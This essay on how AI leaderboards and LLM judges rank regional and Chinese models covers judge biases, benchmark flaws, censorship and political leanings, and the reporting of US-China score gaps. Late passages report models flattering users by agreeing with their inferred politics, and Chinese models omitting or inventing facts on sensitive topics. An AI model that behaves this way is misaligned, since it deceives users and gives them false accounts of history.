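- Judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, against 60.2% for people. On overall quality, the gap grew to 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. A regional model that gives short answers would lose more ground with a judge than with voters.
- Several judges favoured whichever answer came first, although the strongest ones hardly did. Lushtaku and colleagues showed their judge each pair in only one order, so this bias could have shifted all eight models' win rates.
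- In nine of twelve tests, a judge favoured answers from its own family of models by 5 to 11 percentage points more than people or other judges did. That is worth about 35 to 75 Arena points between evenly matched models.

The last bias particularly affects small developers, because the usual judges come from large American and Chinese companies. In the Polish and Ukrainian results above, Google made both the judge and the opponent. Any such bias would have lowered the win rates of all eight models, so it cannot explain why EuroLLM trailed Qwen.

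Using several judges does not solve the problem, because they make the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people, and a majority vote among them did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Reading their explanations does not help much either, because when a judge chose wrongly, its explanation was usually a coherent argument for the wrong answer.

The non-English results come from 19 or 20 prompts and 86 to 200 pairs per language. One annotator judged each pair, and a colleague then reviewed the work. These results are enough to show that a judge's average performance can hide serious failures, but not to rank languages by how well judges handle them.

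Another bias affects judges that rate one answer at a time. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The judges gave higher ratings in languages with less text online. Prompted language models rated the same content about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a 1–5 scale in the highest-rated languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in the lowest-rated, such as Italian and French. Judges also tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, although that explained only part of the difference.

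This bias is easy to miss because the usual check is whether a judge picks the better of two answers, and the judges often did so more than 90% of the time in every language. If both answers are in Hindi, both get the bonus and it cancels, so the comparisons in JudgeArena should be mostly safe. The bonus does distort comparisons of ratings from different languages, so a model averaging 4.5 in Hindi may be no better than one averaging 4.1 in Italian.

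Such ratings can therefore overstate a regional model's quality. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, for example, reports that three leading judges gave the Saudi-built model 4.92 out of 5 for generating text and 4.21 for handling dialects. Arabic was among the most generously rated languages in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, so the ALLaM scores could be compared with another model's on the same Arabic prompts, but not with a model's ratings in English.

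### Sarvam and Gemma on questions about India

Tests with known answers avoid most questions of taste. Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, produced 3,471 questions about Indian history, law, culture, sport and other subjects, mainly from textbooks and exam guides. The answer to a question about India's oldest football tournament, for example, is the Durand Cup. An AI model drafted and checked the questions, then three people removed the 20–25% that were still faulty. Another model translated the rest into 19 Indian languages.

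The test included Sarvam 30B, an Indian model trained heavily on Indian languages, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, but not Sarvam's larger 105B model. A smaller Gemma model graded the answers against the official ones, and the table shows the percentage it marked correct for each model.

| Language of the question | Gemma 4 31B | Sarvam 30B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.2 | 48.7 | 13.5 |
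| Gujarati | 58.1 | 40.7 | 17.4 |
| Marathi | 60.7 | 35.0 | 25.7 |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 38.6 | 28.3 |
| Six others | 56.9–62.3 | 33.2–38.4 | 23.7–23.9 |

The gap between Sarvam and Gemma widened in Indian languages. Sarvam scored 8 to 16 points lower than it did in English, while Gemma did better in Hindi than in English. If training on Indian languages gave Sarvam an advantage, the gap should have narrowed.

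Gemma's art scores in the last row don't fit a test with 233 art questions. The paper gives Gemma 69.3% in Assamese, but 161 correct answers would be 69.1% and 162 would be 69.5%. Its art scores in the other five languages don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers either. These figures may be estimates, or may come from a different number of questions. The nearly identical gaps in six languages are another reason for caution. The art scores in English, Gujarati, Marathi and Hindi do correspond to whole numbers, and those languages include both the narrowest and the widest gap.

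The judge belongs to the same family as the winner, but favouritism is unlikely to matter much when answers are one to five words long. For the English questions, Jain and colleagues also ran a check that counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact official wording, and Gemma still led by 37.3% to 27.7%. They did not repeat this check in the Indian languages, where names often have several accepted spellings. The judge also marked answers in the wrong language as incorrect, so a model that correctly named the Durand Cup but replied in English to a Hindi question would have received no credit.

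Gemma and Sarvam have nearly the same number of parameters, but Gemma uses all of them for every word it produces. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time and so takes less computation to run. Jain and colleagues say that because of this and other differences, they cannot attribute the gap to Sarvam's training data. It is fair to conclude that Indian-language training did not make Sarvam better than a strong general model on facts about India. The test covered only short facts, so it does not show which model writes better Hindi.

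### Arabic-built models on HELM Arabic

Arabic has more fixed tests than most languages outside the few best-resourced ones. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes a leaderboard that combines seven of them, including school exams, grammar questions and safety questions. *HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, reports that the model LLM-X had the highest average and led on six of the seven tests. The best open model was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B.

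LLM-X comes from Arabic.AI, which helped produce the leaderboard. This is a clear conflict of interest, although outsiders can check the scoring because the leaderboard publishes every prompt and answer. Whether the result is a win for Arabic-built models is also debatable, because the leaderboard lists LLM-X as a multilingual model, while Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard* describes it as the only non-open model there trained specifically for Arabic.

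In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), open models built or adapted for Arabic, including Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, did worse than both the closed and the open multilingual models. Mai and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Arabic models are older. The newest Arabic family, AceGPT-v2, dates from October 2024, while the comparison includes models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

In June 2026 the leaderboard's makers disclosed that their software had left out the passages that some questions in two of the seven tests refer to. They fixed the bug in version 2.0 and reported slight changes to some scores, but the findings above come from the first version. The bug affected every model and could have blurred differences in reading ability, but it is unlikely to have pushed the open Arabic models to the bottom.

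*HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026), a later leaderboard for business uses, gave similar results. LLM-X was again first, with an average of 0.826 out of 1, Gemma 4 31B was third with 0.738, and the open Arabic models again did worse. On questions about United Arab Emirates law, the best model scored 0.99 with the relevant statute in the prompt, but without it the top score was 0.495, from LLM-X. General models evidently have not learned much local law, which leaves room for a regional model to do better, but the leading Arabic specialist also got about half of the questions wrong without the statute.

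Test questions can be wrong too. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) checked 12 Arabic question sets with two AI models and had native speakers review the doubtful cases. It discarded 436 of the 14,163 questions (about 3%) in ArabicMMLU, the school-exam test in HELM Arabic, but more than 80% in certain subjects. Some had no correct option, and others referred to a missing table. In another set, about Arab culture, some official answers were stereotypes about a nation or sex, so a model could lose points for rejecting them. Overall, the discarded questions make up only about 1% of the total, so they probably did not reverse many rankings.

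### What fixed tests miss

American models lead general-knowledge tests even in languages where voters might not rank them first. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* uses a translated exam, and a Google or Anthropic model leads in all 16 languages it shows, from Chinese to Yoruba. Those two companies made all of the top five models in Chinese, which scored 92 to 94. The models date from early 2026 or before and have since been replaced by newer ones. But in early 2025, Anthropic's models did poorly with the Chinese public on FlagEval-Arena and with Arena's Chinese-language voters. Because the exam and the votes cover different generations of models, this is only a hint that speakers value different qualities from those the exams measure.

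Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared the "thinking" and ordinary versions of three Chinese open models, from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The thinking versions did far better on MT-AIME24, a set of translated competition mathematics problems, and on INCLUDE, which uses exam questions from many countries. On Arena, they often did no better than the ordinary versions.

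The reason seems to be that such tests mostly measure mathematics and factual recall. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted the errors of Alibaba's thinking model by hand. Every error on the mathematics problems in French, Russian and Thai was a mistake in reasoning rather than a failure to understand the question. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. A developer could therefore raise a model's Korean test score by improving its mathematics, without improving its Korean.

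Their alternative is to have a model translate an English text into another language and back. A judge then compares the result with the original and subtracts points for errors, from 1 for awkward wording to 25 for a complete loss of meaning. Because both texts are in English, the judge doesn't need to know the other language, which avoids the doubts about judges in smaller languages. In seven languages, including Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian, this method ranked the six models in almost the same order as their Arena scores, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation with Arena scores was −0.09 for the mathematics test and −0.26 for INCLUDE.

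With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that one neighbouring pair swapped places. A random order would be at least that close about once in 120 tries, so the agreement is probably real. The negative figures are less informative, because with so few models neither is distinguishable from zero. The six are also three models in two versions each, and none was built for a language other than English or Chinese. The study supports cautious use of fixed tests to rank large general models by what voters like. It provides no evidence that voters would rank Sarvam or ALLaM higher than the tests do.

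Round-trip translation can also hide bad writing. If a model's Japanese is accurate but stiff or too familiar, the English that comes back may be perfect. A Japanese voter would notice the problem, and so might a regional developer who had worked on politeness and tone.

Fixed tests are still informative when the model stays the same and only the language changes. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, had small models play simple games against themselves, with each side using a different language. A model generally won more often in the languages where it scored better on a translated exam, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.92 depending on the model. An exam can therefore show that a model is weaker in Hebrew than in English, but it is less useful for showing which of two models Hebrew speakers would prefer.

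### Language skill and model size

Regional models are usually small because their makers have less money. Lushtaku and colleagues found that win rates on their main English tests rose steadily with size among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Polish model would therefore probably lose to a general model several times its size, even if its Polish training had worked well. The Arabic results suggest that older models are at a similar disadvantage.

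The Basque arena separated the effect of language training from that of model size. Basque training alone added more than 300 points to a small model's score, and an adapted model nearly nine times as large scored 91 points higher than that. The Indian and Arabic tests don't compare a regional model with the general model it was built from, so they cannot measure the effect of the regional training.

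Whether to allow for a model's size depends on the decision. Someone in Warsaw who wants the best available Polish answer has no reason to care that a model is small. For that person, the low scores of Apertus and EuroLLM are evidence that a fairer vote would not place them near the top. A ministry deciding whether to pay for Polish training needs to know how much it improves a model of a given size, and so does a company that must run its model on its own modest servers. In a global ranking that mixes sizes, a small model can place low even if its Polish training worked.

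The case for regional models is strongest in languages that general models handle badly. The round-trip study passed English texts through chains of four languages, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. On chains of widely used languages, Google's Gemini 3 Flash preserved the meaning well enough in 97% of cases. On the African and South American chains, it did so in 59% of cases, and 16 of the 22 models did so in less than 10%. One weak language can lower a whole chain's score, so the test exaggerates the difficulty of the others. Even so, a model that writes good Hausa or Guarani could be much more useful to speakers of those languages than its global ranking suggests.

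The leading general models already perform well in Hindi and Arabic. Gemma 4 31B preserved meaning in 90% of cases across a chain of Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi. This is consistent with its lead over Sarvam on facts about India, and it makes it harder for a regional developer to win on fluency alone.

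## Political topics and differences in values

Besides writing well, a regional model can handle religion, history or politics in the way its public prefers or its government demands. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require every public-facing model to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review, according to *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), the news agency IANS's summary of an East Asia Forum article. Arena's voters might mark a model down for complying, though voters in China might reward it.

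However, politics can change a score only through individual votes. A voter has to ask a political question, the two models have to answer it differently, and the voter has to care more about that difference than about length, tone or layout.

### The share of political prompts

The prompt categories in LMArena's 2025 analysis include coding and mathematics but not politics. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) estimates that political messages appeared in about 3.9% of 991,075 conversations that people held on Arena and on a demo of the chatbot Vicuna between April and August 2023.

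Zu defines politics broadly, to include elections and war but also asking how a state benefit works or drafting a complaint to a public agency. An AI model did the labelling, and Zu compared its labels with human labels for 3,000 messages. The model labelled 1,543 of these political, but the human coders agreed on only 1,188, so the 3.9% share of political conversations is more likely to be too high than too low. Users gave their own opinion in 10.6% of the political conversations, or about 0.4% of all conversations. In most of the others they wanted information or help with a text, which leaves less room for two competent models' answers to differ.

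In a separate collection of ChatGPT conversations, Zu found that 5.8% of those from sub-Saharan Africa were political, compared with 2.3% of those from North America. Arena's share of political conversations may therefore have risen as its users became more international, but nobody has published a newer figure.

The French arena, *compar:IA*, seems to attract more political prompts than Arena. The paper on *compar:IA* lists "Politics & Government" at 6.43% of topic labels. The category has 52,915 labels, which implies a total of about 823,000, but the site had only a little over 600,000 prompts, so some prompts must have several labels. Those 52,915 labels equal 8.8% of 600,000 prompts, or 13.2% of the roughly 401,000 prompts in the paper's language table, so the true share of prompts is probably between 9% and 13%. School use may explain some of the difference from Arena, since a pupil's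 question about how parliament works would count as politics.

### What the arenas filter out

Arena's vote filters don't target politics, but they could still remove some votes on political prompts. If many visitors paste in the same question about Tiananmen Square to find out whether a model is Chinese, the limit on common prompts would discard some of their votes.

Arena's founding paper also reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) lists China's one-child policy and anti-corruption purges among the subjects that set off this tool. If Arena leaves flagged conversations out of the ranking, it may lose some of the prompts on which Chinese and Western models differ most.

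The operators of compar:IA describe only a privacy filter, which removes about 5% of conversations from the published data. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues write that FlagEval-Arena, the Chinese arena, blocks "unsafe model output", but they do not define the term. Chinese rules on political content probably influence what counts as unsafe. Voters might never see an answer that criticised the Communist Party, so FlagEval-Arena cannot show whether the Chinese public would have liked it.

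### How Chinese models answer sensitive questions

Chinese models refuse questions on subjects that are sensitive in China far more often than Western models do. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus that tested nine models on 145 such questions. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of them and the Western models 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they wrote less, and they more often disputed the question's premise, left out key information or invented facts.

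This reluctance does not extend to politics in general. *Longitudinal Monitoring* tracked refusals on a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, less often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (3.9%) but more often than GPT-5 (1.2%).

Refusals have also become a less reliable sign of censorship. Ozerov (2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions about China for the testing company Vals AI, and scored the answers from −1 (least favourable to the Chinese government) to +1 (most favourable). DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, but other recent Chinese models rarely do, and often endorse official positions instead. This probably helps them in an arena, because any voter can see a refusal, while a voter who doesn't know the subject well may prefer a fluent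 answer that repeats the government's position.

The models do not divide neatly by country. In Ozerov's chart, DeepSeek R1 is at the end favourable to Beijing and xAI's Grok 4.7 is at the critical end. But South Korea's Solar Pro 4 falls among the Chinese models, and MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is less favourable to Beijing than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Ozerov asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

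#### The language of the question

The same model can give different answers in different languages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In late 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the gap was much larger for Chinese models. Answers in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, were slightly less favourable than those in Simplified.

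Arena's language mix therefore reduces the effect of censorship on its scores, because about half of its battles are in English, in which Kimi was far less censored. A reader who uses Kimi's global score to predict how it will handle Chinese political history in Chinese would be relying mostly on votes about less censored answers.

#### The downloaded model and the official service

A developer can censor a model in training, which changes the weights, or add filters to its online service. People who download the weights avoid the filters, but the censorship from training remains. IANS reports that DeepSeek's models still censor their answers when people run them privately. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* notes that tests of Kimi found differences between its online and downloadable versions.

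Other developers can retrain the weights, with mixed success. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model that researchers had created from it acknowledged "internment-type facilities". MPF's *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish government agency's report, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen leaned less towards Beijing, but the original lean could still come through.

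An Arena score applies to the version voters saw. If Moonshot serves Kimi to Arena through its own API, its answers on sensitive subjects could get different votes than answers from the downloaded weights running on another host. A company choosing a model to run on its own servers can't tell from the score how the model will behave there.

#### Who sets the test

These measurements all start from a view of what a good answer looks like. Ozerov explicitly counts an answer as leaning towards China if it portrays the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article, describes a test by the German company Aleph Alpha in which models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave "balanced" answers on only 17% to 41% of 967 sensitive topics. Aleph Alpha has to decide what counts as balanced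 for each topic, and people in Berlin and Beijing would not always agree on that.

CAISI has a more obvious interest because it is part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it announced that DeepSeek's models had echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary praising an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI's interest doesn't make the finding wrong, and the independent studies reached similar results. But a test made up of one government's talking points can measure agreement only with that government.

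An article on the legal website Just Security that argues for restrictions on Chinese AI goes beyond CAISI's published results. It claims CAISI has found that each new Chinese model aligns more closely with party narratives. In CAISI's published comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking was as censored as an older DeepSeek model in Chinese and less censored in English. CAISI's 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 concentrate on capabilities, cost and security, and give no score for party narratives.

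### Western models have leanings too

Western models have political leanings of their own. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 political orientation tests ten times each in the winter of 2023–24. Most tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre, but the Nolan Test classed most of them as centrists. American developers probably don't account for the whole pattern, because the sample included Alibaba's Qwen. The pattern may have come partly from the tests, which mainly reflect American and British political debates.

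Questionnaires may also exaggerate the political lean that an Arena voter would notice. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially. Arena's users mostly receive free-form answers, which leave room for caveats.

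In a separate experiment, Timoneda tested how six AI systems treat users with different politics. The 7,500 conversations used scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed that identity in small talk, asked the system for its view on a topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the developers had clearly made different choices:

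| System | Behaviour on abortion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Answered and moved towards every user's view |
| Google's Gemma | Declined to take a position with anyone |
| Anthropic's Claude | Took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time, and with almost no one else |
| xAI's Grok | Moved towards conservative users only |

All six models agreed with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the restraint on abortion is a policy rather than an inability to take sides. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held the same position regardless of who asked. Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberals on abortion, so a political score for one release may not apply to the next.

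Western systems also behave differently depending on the language. Timoneda cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese than in other languages, and two Russian models refused very often in Russian. Some of these refusals may be honest, because the researchers also counted cases in which a model did not recognise the person as refusals.

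Political leanings have little effect on a battle between two Western models that share them, because the voter sees no political difference. A model with unusual politics differs from nearly all its opponents, so its politics can raise or lower its score more.

### How far politics can move a score

The arithmetic used earlier for languages also applies to politics. Suppose a censored model wins 50% of its battles on ordinary prompts but 10% on sensitive ones. The table shows its overall win rate and its loss in Arena points for several possible shares of sensitive prompts.

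| Share of prompts that are sensitive | Overall win rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (users stating a political opinion, 2023) | 49.8% | 1 |
| 1% | 49.6% | 3 |
| 3.9% (all political conversations, 2023) | 48.4% | 11 |
| 6.4% (compar:IA's share of topic labels) | 47.4% | 18 |
| 13% (upper estimate for compar:IA's prompts) | 44.8% | 36 |

For a Chinese model on Arena, the true loss is probably near the top of the table. Most political prompts don't involve subjects that Beijing censors, so there is no particular reason for a Chinese model to lose on them. If a quarter of Arena's political conversations touched on such subjects, those conversations would make up about 1% of the total and the model would lose 3 points. Detecting a gap that small would take about 100,000 votes for each model, more than 20 times as many as Arena's leading model had in mid-November 2026.

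The 10% win rate is also pessimistic. Suppose the model refused 45% of sensitive questions, the middle of the range in the PNAS Nexus study. If it won 10% of those battles and half of the others, it would win 32% of sensitive battles overall. If sensitive battles were 1% of the total, it would lose little more than 1 point.

A heavily censored model can therefore rank near the top of Arena. Its score would accurately reflect what voters thought of its coding, advice and prose, but would be almost no evidence of how it handles Chinese history.

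A model that suits its public's values gains almost as little in the ranking. Suppose a model wins 60% of the political battles in its own language and half of all others. If 4% of the prompts in that language are political and the language supplies 5% of Arena's votes, the model gains about 0.1 points in the global ranking and 3 in the language ranking. Even on a national arena where 13% of prompts are political, it would gain only 9 points. On compar:IA, a typical increase in bold text was worth about 30 points, so a developer who wants to climb the ranking has much better options than learning its users' politics.

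The effect could be larger because values are not limited to politics. Advice on marriage, alcohol or raising children also involves values, and no arena reports how often people ask for it. Censorship can also affect answers on other topics. CEIAS describes a 2025 study that found party slogans in DeepSeek R1's answers outside political contexts, and Ozerov found models inserting official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China into routine tasks. Such traits would affect more prompts, but voters would react less strongly to each one. If a trait appeared in 10% of battles and lowered the win rate there from 50% to 45%, it would lower the model's score by about 3.5 points.

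### Whether voters' values change the winner

The calculations above assume that voters with different values would choose different models. The best-known evidence is the PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. About 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers also surveyed them about their backgrounds and views, and asked them to have some of the conversations about their values or controversial subjects. The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and what people chose to talk about.

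PRISM suggests that the choice of voters matters, but it probably overstates how much values matter on Arena, because the researchers steered people towards subjects that few Arena users raise. It also cannot fully separate values from topics. If people in one country ask more about religion, a model that handles religion well will rank higher there even if people everywhere have the same taste in answers. None of the 21 models came from a Chinese company, so the data cannot show whether people in China would prefer a Chinese model's politics.

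Groups can also prefer different models for reasons unrelated to values. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed more than 100,000 battles on an arena run by Scale AI and found that a user's profession strongly shapes which models they prefer. Two countries could therefore rank models differently because one has more programmers among its voters.

Another finding suggests that voters who disagree about politics may still choose the same model. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people rated models' answers to political questions in an American context. They perceived a left-wing slant in many of the answers but preferred more neutral ones. If this is generally true, a conservative and a progressive voter may both pick the more even-handed answer.

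The other is flattery. A model that works out each user's politics and agrees with them could win votes from both sides. On abortion, for example, GPT might win votes this way against a model that declines to answer. Timoneda traces this habit to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Arena also collects human preferences, so it may reward the same habit. The reward is limited, because users rarely reveal their politics and models don't accommodate everyone equally. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models in several families were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones.

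### Local norms and missing facts

People who think a leaderboard should give credit for local norms can point out that every developer already makes political choices. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' behaviour, and Timoneda notes that writing such rules means deciding which questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing. An Indonesian company that writes different rules for questions about religion is making the same kind of choices for a different public, and Arena's voters are poorly placed to judge how well it made them. By this reasoning, Arena scores the Indonesian model lower than Indonesian voters would, though by the arithmetic, political prompts alone would probably account for only a few points.

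The opposing view is that some omissions are defects regardless of who votes. A model that denies the evidence for detention camps in Xinjiang is wrong wherever its users live. MPF adds that people in the EU could encounter Chinese government narratives through a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model. By this factual standard, Arena overrates a censored model, because losing 3 points is a trivial penalty for giving false answers about a country's history.

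Much of the disagreement depends on whether an answer concerns a fact or a value. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots praised China's "whole-process people's democracy" as superior to Western systems. Calling one political system better than another is a judgement that a leaderboard voter may share, whereas denying that an event took place is a factual claim. Many answers combine the two. Taiwan has its own government, which is a fact, but whether it should be part of China is a political question. A model can mislead by presenting Beijing's answer to the political question as if it settled the factual one.

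The argument for giving a model credit for following local norms is strongest when those norms reflect what its public thinks. China's rules require models to reflect values that the state has chosen, so a model's agreement with official positions is not evidence that Chinese users share them. Some users surely do, but an arena that blocks unsafe answers cannot measure how many, and Arena does not publish where its Chinese-language voters live.

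Even a representative vote in China would not settle whether a model leaves out important facts, because people who have never heard of an event cannot penalize an answer for omitting it. Fact-checkers also cannot determine how an Indonesian family would like a model to discuss religion. Combining votes and fixed tests into one score would hide a bad result on either.

A fair version of the fixed test would cover more than China. Ozerov and CAISI both test models on subjects that matter to the Chinese government, but neither has a matching list of subjects on which American or European models might repeat their own governments' positions, so a model could get a perfect score on both tests while accepting every official US claim.

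## How governments and reports use the rankings to compare countries

In its annual *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) compares American and Chinese AI by the difference between their best models' Arena scores. In March, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI gives the 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7% and concludes that the gap between the two countries' models has "effectively closed".

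### How 39 points became 2.7%

The percentage is the 39-point lead divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where Arena chooses to set the scores. If every score were 1,000 points lower, the lead would be 39 out of 464, or 8.4%. If every score were 1,000 points higher, it would be 39 out of 2,464, or 1.6%. On any of these scales, Arena's formula predicts that voters would prefer Claude's answer to Dola-Seed's about 56% of the time.

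Stanford HAI also calculates percentage gaps inconsistently. The best closed model scored 1,503 and the best open-weight model scored 1,454, a gap of 49 points. Stanford HAI gives this gap as 3.3% in the chapter's highlights, dividing by the higher score, and as 3.4% in the main text, dividing by the lower score.

Almost any gap looks small when expressed as a percentage of an Arena score. Stanford HAI writes that the gap between the countries stayed in the single digits over the past year, but a 9% gap would be about 132 points, enough for voters to prefer the leader's answer 68% of the time. In mid-November 2026, Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, still had 84% of the leading model's score, although the leader would win about 80% of battles between the two.

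The gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000. At a gap of 300 points, voters prefer the stronger model's answer about 85% of the time. A fall from 85% to 56% is a large change in Arena voters' preferences, and reporting it as a share of votes would have avoided the problem with the percentage.

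Stanford HAI's claim that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025 is harder to check. The chapter's main dated example is February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405. Stanford HAI describes R1 as trailing in one passage, matching the top American model in another, and surpassing the top American systems in a third. A 5-point gap means o1 would be preferred about 50.7% of the time, so it would have been fair to call the two models level.

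### Warnings that did not reach the headlines

In the highlight after the 2.7% figure, Stanford HAI warns that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, and it later summarizes Singh and colleagues' study of private testing. Neither warning concerns the percentage itself or the languages of the votes. The passage on the two countries also gives no margin of error or win rate, so readers have little information beyond the 2.7%.

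Rogelberg's article in *Fortune* repeated the 39 points and the 2.7% without the warnings, and quoted a Stanford summary saying that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead". Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) put the conclusion in its headline, and an AI-generated digest on the same page added the percentage. Six months later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still quoted "effectively closed" and the 2.7%, although newer models had replaced both of the ones Stanford HAI compared. The Chinese state owns China Daily and has an interest in the claim, but the newspaper quoted Stanford HAI accurately.

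### The gap on Arena after March

The gap has changed several times since Stanford HAI collected its figures. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on a Chinese technology news site, reports the leading scores on Arena's text leaderboard. The table adds Stanford HAI's figures for March and the share of votes that the formula predicts for the leader.

| Date (2026) | Top American model | Top Chinese model | Gap | Leader's predicted share |
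|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, 1503 | Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, 1464 | 39 | 55.6% |
| 12 July | Claude Fable 5, 1505 | Qwen3.7 Max Preview, 1475 | 30 | 54.3% |
| 2 August | Claude Fable 5, 1509 | Qwen3.8 Max, 1496 | 13 | 51.9% |
| 6 September | Claude Fable 5, 1507 | Kimi K3, 1489 | 18 | 52.6% |
| 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Kimi K3, 1488 | 39 | 55.6% |

Stanford HAI's method would have given a lead of 0.9% if it had used scores from early August. With scores from late November, it gives 2.6%, slightly less than in March. The gap was 39 points in both March and November, and the percentage fell only because the method divides the gap by the Chinese score, which had risen.

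The 13-point gap in August depended on a new model with few votes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max entered the table in fifth place, which IT之家 announced in its headline, with 3,327 votes and a 10-point margin of error. Allowing for both models' margins, the true gap could plausibly have been about 1 to 25 points. By 6 September, the model had 13,346 votes, and IT之家 reported that it was in 22nd place with a score of 1480. In late November, after more than 40,000 votes, its score was 1484.

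Comparisons based on each country's best model are prone to this kind of reversal, because early luck helps a model reach the top of its national list. That luck can favour either the American or the Chinese leader, so the gap in any one week is a poor basis for a headline.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1503 on Arena's text leaderboard in both March and November, so it can serve as a baseline for comparing American and Chinese models. Relative to that baseline, the best American score and the best Chinese score each rose by 24 points, so neither country gained on the other over those eight months.

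#### Other leaderboards on the same site

Arena runs separate leaderboards for building web pages and for AI agents, and the American lead there is larger. On 22 November, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 first for web development with 1824 points and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max as the best Chinese model with 1751. That 73-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 60% of the time. The gap changes quickly. It was 29 points in early August, when Kimi K3 was second, and 111 points in early September, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra arrived.

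The agent leaderboard uses a percentage called net improvement instead of a chess-like score. Fable 5.2 led with 27.4%, and Qwen4 Max, in 18th place, was the best Chinese model with 7.3%. IT之家 cautions readers against comparing scores across leaderboards, which is right for the raw numbers. Still, a Chinese model ranked 22nd in chat with a modest gap to the leader, while the best Chinese agent had about a quarter of the leader's net improvement.

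### An index that changed its questions

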